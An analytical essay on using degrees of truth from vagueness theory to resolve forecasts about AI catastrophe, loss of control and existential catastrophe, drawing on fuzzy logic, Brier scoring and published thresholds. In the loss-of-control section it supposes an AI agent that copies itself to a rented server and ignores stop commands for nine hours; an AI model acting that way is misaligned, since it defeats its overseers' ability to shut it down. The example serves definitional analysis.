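# Degrees of truth for graded catastrophe and the partial resolution of forecasts

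## Vague harm words, degrees of truth and degrees of belief

A forecasting question is about a future event and has a date by which someone will settle the answer. Most such questions allow only the answers yes and no. But harm comes in degrees, and many words for it, such as "catastrophe" and "loss of control", have no exact lower limit. Degree-of-truth theories are proposals in logic and philosophy for dealing with such words. Under these theories, a claim can be true to some degree between 0 and 1, rather than only true or false.

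Take the question "Will AI cause a catastrophe by the end of 2035?" and three ways in which the period might end:

- **Outcome A.** Nothing happens. The claim "AI caused a catastrophe" is false, so its degree of truth is 0.
- **Outcome B.** A middling disaster happens. An AI-run attack on power and hospital systems kills ten thousand people in one country, which recovers within a year. The claim is true to degree 0.5.
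- **Outcome C.** An unmistakable catastrophe happens. A pathogen that an AI system designed kills fifty million people. The claim is true to degree 1.

Suppose nobody disputes AI's part in B or C, so that "catastrophe" is the only doubtful word. The figure of 0.5 for B is a stipulation for now, and how to justify such a number is a separate problem.

### Borderline cases and the paradox of the heap

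Outcome B is a borderline case of "catastrophe", meaning that the word neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply. Some borderline cases disappear on closer inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom people cannot classify by sight as obese or not obese. His mother may settle the question by weighing and measuring him. If no possible method would settle it, the doubt comes from the concept of obesity, not the means of testing. In the first weeks after B, officials may not know how many people have died, and a better count could remove some of the doubt. If informed people still hesitate over the word once officials know every death and every dollar lost, more counting will not help. In 1902 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed this kind of uncertainty to indeterminacy in speakers' habits of language.

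Vagueness in this sense is different from a lack of detail. Machina (1976) points out in *Truth, Belief, and Vagueness* that a belief can leave a great deal open and still be precise, so long as it is determinate which facts would make it true. "AI will kill more than a million people by 2035" leaves open where, when and how, but it is far more precise than "AI will cause a catastrophe" because a full count of the deaths would settle it.

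"Catastrophe" is vague in more than one way. Égré (2026) notes in *Vagueness* that with many words it is unclear which features matter, how to weigh them against each other, and where the line falls. Two people can disagree about B because one counts mainly deaths and the other mainly whether the country recovered. Égré also cites psychological work from 1978 on everyday categories, in which people disagreed with one another about whether an elevator is a vehicle and were inconsistent in their own answers. A panel of judges would probably split over B in much the same way, and some judges might rule differently a month later.

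The lack of a boundary leads to an old puzzle, the sorites paradox (from *soros*, Greek for "heap"), which historians usually credit to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The original concerns grains of wheat. With deaths in place of grains, and everything else about the disasters alike, it runs:

1. A disaster that kills fifty million people is a catastrophe.
2. If a disaster that kills *n* people is a catastrophe, then so is a disaster that kills *n* − 1.
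3. Therefore a disaster that kills one person is a catastrophe.

Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1, and premise 2 seems plausible, since it is hard to believe that a single death could separate catastrophes from lesser disasters. Yet applying premise 2 49,999,999 times leads to a conclusion that nobody who uses the word in its ordinary sense would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that the argument works equally well in the other direction. If one death is not a catastrophe, and adding one more death never turns a lesser disaster into a catastrophe, then no disaster is ever a catastrophe. Rejecting premise 2 is also problematic, because it seems to imply that catastrophe begins at some exact number of deaths.

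Degree theorists reply that premise 2 is very nearly, but not fully, true. The two main rival theories don't use degrees of truth. According to epistemicism, "catastrophe" has a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it lies. According to supervaluationism, a claim is true only if it is true on every sharpening (every admissible way of drawing an exact boundary for the vague word).

### Where degrees of truth came from

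A degree of truth is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how true a claim is of a situation in which all the relevant facts are fixed. In Machina's example, a gardener named Horatio soaks a flower bed, throws young petunias on top of the soil and leaves them there. Machina thinks there is no simple yes or no answer to whether Horatio planted petunias. The claim that he did is certainly truer than it would be if he had dumped the plants in the garbage.

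Machina distinguishes degrees of truth from other things people mean by "truer". A degree of truth does not measure how certain anyone is, or how close a false claim came to being true. "All crows are black" is false if a few crows are not black. Likewise, if AI kills 990,000 people, the forecast "AI will kill at least a million people" is false, and coming close does not make it partly true. Outcome B is different because, on a degree theory, the disaster in B was a catastrophe to some extent.

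The idea of intermediate truth values came partly from questions about the future. *Many-Valued Logic*, by Marcos, Přenosil and Égré, traces the first explicit systems to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, who in 1920 published a logic with a third value besides true and false. The third value stood for possibility, and Łukasiewicz's doubts about two-valued logic concerned claims about a future that is still open. Forecasters now use probabilities for such claims, which may be one reason why intermediate truth values and probabilities are easy to mix up. Others came to the subject from vague words. Peirce sketched three-valued tables of his own, though they appeared in print only much later. The French mathematician Émile Borel, whom Égré quotes, wrote in 1907 that questions about whether a word like "heap" applies are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". Borel proposed using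 probability to replace the sudden step from "not a heap" to "heap" with a smooth curve.

A more general treatment came from engineering. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, described classes that objects can belong to by degrees. A membership function, which is a rule that turns a measured quantity into a number from 0 to 1, fixes how far each object belongs. For the class of numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested these values:

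| Number | Grade of membership |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 1 |

Zadeh called such a function precise "albeit subjective", meaning that another person could reasonably choose other values. The number 10 is not random, and its grade of 0.2 is not a one-in-five chance of anything. Zadeh described the notion as "completely nonstatistical in nature", because the imprecision comes from the lack of sharp criteria for membership. He added in a footnote that the grades could be read as truth values, which would give a logic with a continuum of truth values.

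Joseph Goguen took up that suggestion in 1969 and proposed an infinite-valued logic for vague language. Machina brought the approach to philosophers in 1976, arguing that most of what people believe is vague and that logic ought to cover such beliefs.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington later developed a different kind of degree, the "verity", which Decock and Douven (2017) explain as a claim's closeness to clear truth. Edgington assumes that verities follow the same mathematical laws as probabilities, though they do not measure anyone's uncertainty. She also denies that they are new truth values. According to the chapter *Verities and truth-values*, this denial depends on one particular conception of truth.

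The fullest recent defence of degrees of truth is Smith's (2008) book *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*. Williams (2011), reviewing the book in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, summarises its starting point as the idea that a word is vague when things that are very similar in the relevant respects always yield claims that are very similar in respect of truth. If "catastrophe" is vague in this sense and two disasters differ by one death, calling one a catastrophe must be almost exactly as true as calling the other a catastrophe. A theory with only two truth values cannot allow two claims to be almost, but not exactly, equally true.

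Smith was arguing against the majority. In another review of the book, also titled *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, Fermüller (2010) observes that philosophers had almost universally rejected theories of vagueness built on fuzzy logic, and that linguists mostly manage without degrees of truth. A forecaster can use the numbers without first defending Smith's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one logician, Hyde, who uses an infinite-valued logic purely as a formal device, without committing to the view that truth comes in degrees.

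### Credence, resolution and the Brier score

Forecasters already use another number between 0 and 1, called a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim. A credence of 1 is certainty that the claim is true, and a credence of 0 is certainty that it is false. Before a fair coin is tossed, a credence of 0.5 in heads is reasonable. Two forecasters with different evidence can have different credences in the same claim without either making a mistake.

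Here is how the two kinds of number might look side by side for one forecaster, on the assumption that A, B and C are the only possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Forecaster's credence that it will happen | Degree of truth of "AI caused a catastrophe" if it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 |

The credences add up to 1 because exactly one of the outcomes will happen. The degrees of truth can add up to 1.5 because each applies to a different possible situation. News about AI systems or their safeguards would change only the credences, while a dispute about what "catastrophe" means would change only the degrees of truth.

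On a forecasting platform, somebody writes a question, sets a deadline and usually adds some conditions for a yes, and people submit forecasts. After the deadline a resolver, perhaps a staff member or a panel of judges, looks at what happened and announces the official answer. This step is the question's resolution. On a prediction market, people trade contracts, which usually pay 1 if the question resolves yes and 0 if it resolves no. Someone who buys at 0.30 will gain 0.70 or lose 0.30. That price looks cheap to a trader whose credence in yes is 0.40, because they expect an average payout of 0.40, and expensive to a trader whose credence is 0.20. Because buying and selling push the price towards a balance of such opinions, many people read it as a rough probability of yes.

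Platforms where people state probabilities instead of trading commonly grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Leaving B aside for now, suppose a forecaster puts 0.3 on the catastrophe question. If C happens, the question resolves yes and the score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If A happens, it resolves no and the score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

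The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Write *p* for a forecaster's real credence in yes and *r* for the number the forecaster reports. The score the forecaster should expect is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on *r*, and it is smallest when *r* equals *p*. With a real credence of 0.3, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Rounding down to 0 raises that to 0.30, and hedging up to 0.5 raises it to 0.25. A scoring rule like this one is called proper because stating one's real expectation gives the best expected score.

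All of this assumes that the resolver can tell whether the answer is yes or no. If B happens, the resolver has to pick one anyway, and a forecaster who said 0.3 scores 0.49 for a yes or 0.09 for a no. Even if everyone agrees on the facts of the disaster, the score depends on how one person interprets the word "catastrophe".

### Two forecasters at one half

Suppose Marta is certain that B will happen, while Owen is certain that it won't and thinks A and C equally likely. If we ask each of them for a single number on the catastrophe question, both may well answer 0.5.

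For Marta, that number is a degree of truth. She is certain about what will happen, but the word only half fits it, and waiting until 2035 will teach her nothing relevant to the answer. Owen's number is a credence. He expects the claim to turn out wholly true or wholly false and doesn't yet know which, though he will by the deadline.

Degrees of truth are easy to confuse with degrees of belief, especially if one accepts Smith's view, as Williams reports it, that the ideal credence in a half-true claim is one half. The mathematics alone is not enough to distinguish them either. *Quantitative supervaluationism* (Iacona and Iaquinto, 2025) sets out a formal system that gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1, and shows that the number can be read in two separate ways. It can be a degree of truth, which is the combined weight of all the sharpenings on which the sentence is true, or an epistemic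 measure, which bears on how far it is rational to accept the sentence.

The difference matters when someone has to act on the forecast. Marta expects ten thousand deaths. Owen assigns a probability of one half to no deaths and one half to fifty million, so his average is twenty-five million. A relief agency that heard only "0.5" would not know whether to equip a few hundred hospitals for a disaster that is certainly coming or to prepare for a pandemic that may never arrive.

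## Deciding whether a harm word calls for degrees

Marta's answer of 0.5 makes sense only if the claim "AI caused a catastrophe" can be half true. Harm comes in degrees, but it doesn't follow that truth does. If a worse version of outcome B killed twenty thousand people instead of ten thousand and was otherwise the same, any statement of the number of deaths would still be either right or wrong. It would also be simply true that the worse version was more catastrophic than B, and someone could be sure of this with no idea whether either disaster counts as a catastrophe. Degrees of truth come into question only for the plain claim that B was a catastrophe.

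A question writer can therefore ask about the amount of harm without any theory of partial truth, either by asking for a number of deaths or by asking whether one period will be worse than another. Comparisons work best when they depend on a single measure. Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, points out that "tall" is vague while "taller" is not, but is less sure that the contrast holds for words such as "clever" and "good", which depend on several things at once. "Catastrophic" also depends on several things. If one disaster kills ten thousand people in a country that soon recovers, and another kills six thousand in a country that never does, it may be unclear which was more catastrophic.

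### Degrees of a property and degrees of truth

Linguists have a well-developed account of degrees in which sentences are still either true or false. As Kennedy describes it, "tall" expresses a relation between a person and a height, which holds when the person is at least that tall. The rest of the sentence usually supplies the height. In "Kim is six feet tall" it is six feet, and in "Kim is taller than Lee" Kim's height has to exceed Lee's. In "Kim is tall" no word supplies a height, so many linguists posit an unpronounced element that brings in a standard from the context. The sentence is true if Kim reaches that standard and false otherwise. If harm words work the same way, B has a degree of severity, the context sets a standard for "catastrophic", and B either meets it or falls short. People then hesitate over B because they are unsure where the standard lies.

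Everett's *A Simple Logic for Comparisons and Vagueness* builds this separation into a formal logic. Each simple claim has an ordinary truth value and also a "how much" value from 0 to 1. The second value determines how claims compare, and a claim is true if its second value matches a separate standard for the word. "B was catastrophic" could have a how-much value of 0.5 and be entirely false if the standard is 0.7. So a number between 0 and 1 attached to a harm claim need not be a degree of truth.

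Some of the evidence for the linguists' approach comes from comparisons between near-equals. If Kim is 90 centimetres tall and Lee 89.5, "Kim is taller than Lee" is fine, but "Kim is tall compared to Lee" sounds odd. Speakers resist using the bare adjective to separate two such similar heights, even when the sentence seems to call for it. Kennedy argues that this is easier to explain if both forms come from an underlying relation to degrees than if speakers build "taller" out of "tall". However, linguists know of no language in which speakers pronounce the supposed extra element. There is also little evidence for extending the analysis beyond adjectives and certain verbs to other vague words, including nouns such as "catastrophe".

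The degree-of-truth theorist objects to the standard itself, because it would let a single death separate a true claim of catastrophe from a false one. Smith calls this the jolt problem. In *These degrees go to eleven* (2022), Cintula, Grimau, Smith and colleagues grant that the linguists' theories give rich analyses of comparatives and that earlier fuzzy theories did not. They develop a fuzzy logic to close that gap while keeping the fuzzy solution to the sorites paradox, and they think it is now up to the linguists to match that solution.

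One can accept that there is a jolt problem without accepting a continuum of truth values. Smith admits not knowing how many values are needed, but rules out three because no middle value could be very close to both truth and falsity. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2022), in *Tolerance and degrees of truth*, reply that this depends on what the middle value means. If it means "indeterminate", a judge considering ever smaller disasters must at some point change verdict, and the jolt returns. But if it means that a competent speaker could say either "catastrophe" or "not a catastrophe", the last clear catastrophe and the first middling disaster can still receive the same verdict. More speakers may say "catastrophe" of one middling disaster than of another, but Cobreros and colleagues see no need to give each proportion its own truth value.

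This is a persuasive account of reasoning with vague words, because Smith's own test of whether an argument is valid depends only on whether each value is above, below or exactly one half. The account is less helpful for settling forecasts, because giving every middling disaster the same 0.5 would treat one that fell just short of a clear catastrophe like one that barely resembled a catastrophe.

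Forecasters needn't wait for philosophers and linguists to agree. In practice, the two sides differ in the rule they would use to settle a question. A linguist's rule would switch the answer from no to yes at a set standard, whereas a degree theorist's rule would raise it gradually. Which rule suits a question depends a good deal on the harm word it uses.

### Words with a natural limit

Some gradable words have an obvious cutoff. A thing is bent if it has any bend, and straight, strictly speaking, only if it has none. Kennedy calls such adjectives absolute and shows how they differ from words like "tall". If one rod is more bent than another, the first must be bent, but the taller of two people need not be tall. "Slightly" and "completely" help tell the two types apart. "Slightly bent" and "completely straight" are ordinary English, while "completely long" is not, and "slightly long" sounds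 right only if it means slightly too long.

Several harm words have a standard at one end of their scale, as "bent" and "straight" do. "Damaged" resembles "bent", since a small amount of damage is enough. "Extinct" resembles "straight", since a species with ten living members is not extinct. A yes or no is usually adequate for such words. The number of deaths also has natural limits, at one and at everybody, but the ordinary standard for "catastrophe" lies somewhere in the wide range between them.

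Control also ranges from none to complete, so "loss of control" might mean losing any of it or all of it.

### Loss of control

Two prominent definitions of loss of control differ in roughly this way. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The first International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts published in January 2025, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

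Suppose an AI agent managing a company's servers copies itself to a rented machine and keeps running for nine hours despite commands to stop, until the hosting firm cuts the power. This looks like a loss of control under the Code's definition, because the engineers could not reliably shut the agent down during those nine hours. It does not look like one under the Report's definition, because there was a way to regain control and the hosting firm used it.

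Most of the disagreement about this incident comes from using two definitions. A question writer can remove that disagreement by choosing one, which is better than settling the question at 0.5. Each definition is still vague, though. If an agent ignores one stop command in a hundred, it is hard to say whether people can still "reliably" shut it down. If the hosting firm had been in a hostile country, people could argue over whether the path to regaining control was "clear". Once the writer has picked a definition, degrees of truth are a sensible way to handle these doubts.

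Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that most writers on the subject never say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view people need not control an AI system to be in control of what they care about, and they can lose control without any AI gaining it. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. Being in control takes four things:

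- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- subsystems whose goals fit the larger ones.

Each of these can fail partly, so Chin and colleagues deny that control is all or nothing. Control also depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. In the server incident, the engineers lost control of one agent. The company may have continued serving its customers throughout, in which case it kept control at the level it cared about most. The hosting firm never lost control of its machine, and humanity's loss of control was negligible.

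This is a good reason for a question to name the people and goals concerned, but a weaker reason for grading truth. "The engineers lost control of the agent" and "the company lost control of its business" are different claims, and the first can be wholly true while the second is wholly false. A resolver who averaged them would get a middling number that described neither. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, whom Chin and colleagues cite, instead grade losses of control by severity and persistence. Those are degrees of a property, and turning them into degrees of truth would take a further step.

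*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also defines loss of control very broadly. It accepts that, under its definition, people have long been able to lose control through AI far below superintelligence. A forecasting question that used this definition without naming an important goal would probably resolve yes almost at once.

### Existential catastrophe

With "existential catastrophe" the vagueness is easier to locate. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, works through a series of candidate definitions, of which these are the main types:

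| Basis | An existential catastrophe is… | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | It leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. |
| Value | an event that costs humanity's future a large fraction of its value | Nobody can be certain, when the event happens, how much value it will cost. |
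| Expected value | an event that costs humanity's future a large fraction of its expected value | It requires a choice of whose probabilities to use, or which kind. |
| Potential | the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | If "potential" means the best future still possible, almost nothing destroys it. |

Greaves leans towards expected value and argues that "potential", properly understood, amounts to the same thing. In mathematical form, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

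E[*V*, *p*] − E[*V*, *p*<sub>C</sub>] > *α* (E[*V*, *p*] − E[*V*, *p*<sub>X</sub>]).

Here *V* is value and *p* is a set of probabilities based on the evaluator's evidence. The subscripts indicate the probabilities supposing that *C* happens, or that *X*, humanity's immediate and painless extinction, does. The left side is the expected value that *C* removes, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would remove. So *C* qualifies if it does more than a fraction *α* of the damage that extinction would do.

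The definition's boundary is vague because *α* need only be "a large fraction". Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable, and regards the looseness as desirable because the concept is loose. If immediate extinction has a value of 0 and the present expectation is 100, a dictatorship that lowers the expectation to 30 removes 70 per cent of the value. This is an existential catastrophe if *α* is 50 per cent but not if *α* is 90 per cent. Each choice of *α* is a sharpening in the sense explained earlier.

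Converting the 70 per cent loss into a degree of truth requires a membership function, and somebody has to justify its shape. The share lost can't be used directly as the degree of truth. An event that removed 5 per cent of the future's value would be terrible, but calling it an existential catastrophe would be plainly false, not true to degree 0.05.

The choice between value and expected value also determines which kind of number a forecaster needs. Suppose a takeover leaves a 60 per cent chance of losing everything and a 40 per cent chance of full recovery. By the value definition, whether it was an existential catastrophe depends on how things turn out, and the right response for now is a credence of 0.6. By the expected-value definition, it has already removed 60 per cent of the expected value. That loss lies between the two suggested values of *α*, so the takeover is a borderline case.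 Adding "expected" therefore replaces uncertainty about the future with vagueness about the present. It also makes the question easier to resolve by a deadline, since under the value definition a resolver could have to wait centuries.

It can also be hard to say when a catastrophe happened. In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and the public later finds out. The discovery is terrible news, but intuitively the catastrophe happened at the takeover. If the evaluator simply updates on the news, expected value falls sharply and the discovery itself counts as a catastrophe. To avoid this, Greaves prefers to ask what the event would bring about, not what it would be evidence for. Anyone writing a question with a deadline needs to make the same choice, or a discovery in 2034 could make the question resolve yes for a takeover that happened in 2029.

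Most of these definitions also require a single event, and there may not be one. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive AI risks, such as a sudden takeover, with accumulative ones, in which many lesser disruptions wear down a society until it can't recover. Chin and colleagues cite related work by Kulveit and colleagues on incremental AI disruption that leaves people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". If twenty disruptions each remove 5 per cent of the remaining expected value, none of them comes near 50 per cent, but together they remove about 64 per cent. One of Greaves's other candidates would cover this case, because it compares the expected value at two times instead of measuring the loss from one event. The answer depends on how far apart the two times are, so the question has to state the period.

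### Lines drawn by law and by tournaments

Legislators and tournament organisers usually avoid vagueness by setting a threshold. Smith contrasts "heavy", which is vague, with "weighs over 20 kilograms", which is not vague in the same way. A threshold number of deaths can make "catastrophe" more precise in the same manner. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI models that the governor signed in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" partly by the size of a single incident, which must involve death or serious injury to more than fifty people or more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of several listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity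 within five years.

The tournament's line, a tenth of humanity, is about eight hundred million people. Outcome B, with ten thousand deaths, is far above California's line for deaths and far below the tournament's. Outcome C, a pathogen that kills fifty million people, is also below the tournament's line, though it is clearly a catastrophe in ordinary English. Neither line is a mistake, because the law has to specify which risks companies must manage and the tournament was about threats to humanity as a whole. But forecasts of "AI catastrophe" under the two definitions concern such different events that comparing the percentages would be pointless.

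A line of this kind also deliberately brings back the jolt. An incident that kills or injures fifty people falls on one side of California's line, and an otherwise identical one with fifty-one falls on the other. That is tolerable in a legal duty, because people need to know what the law requires. It matters more in a forecast, where one casualty can reverse the answer and everyone's score.

### When yes or no is good enough

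A yes-or-no harm word works well if borderline outcomes are unlikely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point about existential risk in a reply that Beckstead (2013) published with *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. Bostrom had proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Beckstead objected that smaller lasting changes to the course of civilisation might be just as worth pursuing. Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply likely futures divide into "very good ones and very bad ones". If they vary continuously, he wrote, a more complicated calculation is needed instead.

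In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi call this picture "Dichotomy" and argue against it. They define it as the view that the possible values of humanity's future form two tight clusters, one near zero and one very high, and that nothing anyone does can move the outcome outside them. To show how relying on this view can lead to a worse choice, they imagine a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0 but make every future period 5 per cent less good. If a surviving future is otherwise worth 1, the gain from survival is 0.01 and the loss from a worse future is 0.05, so the government does net harm of 0.04, even though maxipok recommends it.

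One reason to expect two clusters, suggested by Bostrom, is that sufficiently good civilisations might all drift towards the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might take steps never to learn it. Another possible reason is that value has a low upper limit, so almost any decent future comes close to it. They reply that badness seems to have no comparable limit, so futures could still vary widely in how terrible they are.

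MacAskill and Assadi take more seriously the idea that the best use of resources might be a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses. Any future that failed to aim at it would then be almost worthless by comparison. The evidence is thin and mixed. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests a narrower range. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

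Their more general objection is that different groups may divide up the resources of space. If half goes to people who use it very well and half to people who waste it, the future has about half its possible value, even if the value of each group's share is all or nothing. They add that uncertainty about all these questions tends to make intermediate values more likely, because averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one usually gives a distribution without two sharp clusters. They concede that this can fail if the stakes are much higher in the two-cluster case.

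A defender of Dichotomy could reply that if there were thousands of independent groups instead of two, good and bad uses might average out, and most surviving futures would be about equally good. The defender could also retreat to a weaker claim, that most lasting changes for the worse destroy nearly all the value. That might be enough to support Maxipok, which Bostrom called only a rule of thumb. But Bostrom's own reply allowed that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously and affect the long-term outcome accordingly. The possibility of a divided future seems a strong enough reason not to assume two clusters when writing a question about existential catastrophe in the broad sense. Extinction, which Bostrom called "quite dichotomous", is different, and a question about it can safely be yes or no.

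Dichotomy is a thesis about the total value of the long-run future, so even if it is true, it doesn't help with a question about disasters before 2035. That question depends on the probability of an outcome like B. For the forecaster in the earlier table, the probability of a yes is 0.1 if the resolver would not count B as a catastrophe, and three times that, 0.3, if the resolver would. The difference of 0.2 is the probability of B. If that probability were only 0.001, the resolver's reading of "catastrophe" would hardly matter.

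## Assigning a degree of truth to an outcome

So far, we have stipulated outcome B's degree of truth. A question writer who wants a more defensible number needs a membership function, which turns a measured quantity such as deaths or dollars lost into a degree of truth. Building one takes very little mathematics but requires four decisions, each of which can change the result a great deal.

### Building a membership function

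The writer starts by picking a quantity that a resolver can measure after the event and that increases with whatever makes people call a disaster a catastrophe. Deaths are an obvious choice. Money lost also covers disasters that kill nobody, but to include deaths in the total, somebody has to assign a monetary value to a life.

Next, the writer fixes two end points. The claim "AI caused a catastrophe" is fully false at or below the lower one and fully true at or above the upper one. Suppose the writer chooses a hundred deaths and a million deaths. Outcome C, with fifty million deaths, then gets a degree of 1, and so does a disaster that kills two million. It is acceptable for both to get the same degree, although C is far worse. *Truth from comparison* (Marrano, 2016) discusses a similar case, in which Kareem Abdul-Jabbar is taller than Michael Jordan, but it seems fully true of both that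 they are tall.

The writer also has to choose the shape of the function between the end points. A straight line gives every extra death the same weight. B, with ten thousand deaths, would then get a degree of only 0.01, and even a disaster that killed a hundred thousand people would get only 0.1, which seems much too low. A logarithmic function gives the same weight to every tenfold increase instead. If *d* is the number of deaths, the degree of truth between the end points is

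(log₁₀ *d* − log₁₀ 100) / (log₁₀ 1,000,000 − log₁₀ 100) = (log₁₀ *d* − 2) / 4.

For B, log₁₀ *d* is 4, so the degree is 0.5. This matches the stipulated figure only because of the choice of end points. End points of a thousand and ten million are about as reasonable, and they would give B 0.25. The shape of the line also affects the degrees. If *x* is the degree on the logarithmic line, 3*x*² − 2*x*³ gives an S-shaped curve that is flat near the ends and steep in the middle. With the original end points, this curve leaves B at 0.5 but lowers a disaster with a thousand deaths from 0.25 to about 0.16.

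The last decision is how to combine several dimensions, if one isn't enough. In B the country recovers within a year, so someone who thinks catastrophes do lasting damage might give B 0.5 for deaths but only 0.2 for persistence. If a catastrophe has to be both deadly and lasting, the lower number is a natural choice, and B gets 0.2. If either is enough, B gets 0.5. If more of one can make up for less of the other, an average might be better, which gives 0.35 with equal weights. Fuzzy logicians often use the lower number for "and" and the higher for "or", but the writer still has to decide whether the word "catastrophe" involves an "and" or an "or".

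### A scale for loss of control

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) is a useful practice case because it attaches numbers to a vague harm term. It grades losses of control by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt.

They reviewed 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies, looking for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a bad outcome. Forty of the scenarios they found fitted at least one of four rival definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these were concrete enough for the team to estimate the cost of the outcome. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include pandemics, blackouts, a theft of billions of dollars and an email assistant that gradually makes people anxious about writing to each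 other.

Some of the cost estimates come from existing research and others are rough calculations. For a release of biological weapons that throws the world into chaos, Stix and colleagues averaged two estimates of the cost of COVID-19 and got $14.4 trillion. For extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, with an older estimate of $600 trillion, which values each life at $50,000.

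They then divided the range into three bands:

| Band | Events it covers | Cost | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain | From there up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

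Stix and colleagues took the lower boundary from a 2011 US government assessment and adjusted it for inflation. The assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Its threshold for earthquakes, floods and some other events was only $100 million, so they could have chosen a much lower boundary. They found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe in the literature and drew the upper boundary for illustration. They say that none of the boundaries is exact, and Apollo Research calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

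To plot the scenarios, they converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

severity = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

The score is 0 at $1 and 100 at $550 trillion, which is roughly their estimate for extinction. For $1.4 billion, the top of the fraction is about 9.146 and the bottom about 14.740, so the severity is 62. On a linear scale with the same end points, it would be 0.00025:

| Loss | Severity on the logarithmic scale | Severity on a linear scale |
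|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 41 | 0.0000002 |
| $1.4 billion | 62 | 0.00025 |
| $14.4 trillion | 89 | 2.6 |
| $120 trillion | 96 | 22 |
| $550 trillion | 100 | 100 |

A logarithmic scale is sensible for a graph, because on a linear scale the $3 billion theft and the $2.26 trillion blackouts would both appear almost at zero. But the scores themselves have little meaning, because they depend on where the scale starts. If it started at one cent instead of one dollar, the $1.4 billion loss would score 67, and if it started at $1 million, the loss would score 36.

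Measuring harm in money also gives some odd results. At $50,000 a life, the ten thousand deaths in B cost $500 million, a severity of 59, so on deaths alone B would be only a Deviation. The anxiety caused by the email assistant scores 66 and counts as Bounded. Stix and colleagues reached that score by assuming a rise of one percentage point in anxiety disorders among American adults, with $6.32 billion a year in extra medical costs. In practice, the damage to power and hospital systems would probably raise B above Deviation, but the deaths would contribute little to its score. Stix and colleagues accept that cost may not be a perfect proxy for harm, and mention alternatives based on health or wellbeing.

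The graph has a second axis for persistence, but it uses the same dollar estimate as the first. Stix and colleagues explain that the scenarios rarely include enough detail about persistence to calculate it separately, and they think the two dimensions are nearly equivalent for these 12. Each scenario therefore has the same score on both axes. Choosing between the lower score, the higher score and the average makes no difference here, but it would for a disaster like B, which is severe but short.

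Because all 12 scenarios cost more than $1.4 billion, Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not cover smaller events. If they are right, this would help a question writer decide where the degree of truth should start to rise above 0. However, the evidence is thin, because people who write about future AI risks have good reason to pick dramatic examples, and the team excluded any scenario whose cost it could not estimate.

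### From severity to truth

A severity of 62 does not mean it is 62 per cent true that the event was a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues don't suggest that it does, and they describe their units as arbitrary. A million-dollar loss scores 41 on the same scale, and nobody would say it is 41 per cent true that such a loss is a catastrophe.

The philosopher Rosanna Keefe raises this as a general objection to degrees of truth. In a passage that Marrano quotes, she argues that assigning degrees to claims about who is tall only measures people's height a second time. The objection would be fair against anyone who read a severity score as a degree of truth. But degrees of truth can behave differently from the underlying quantity, because height keeps increasing after "tall" has become fully true, as the basketball players show.

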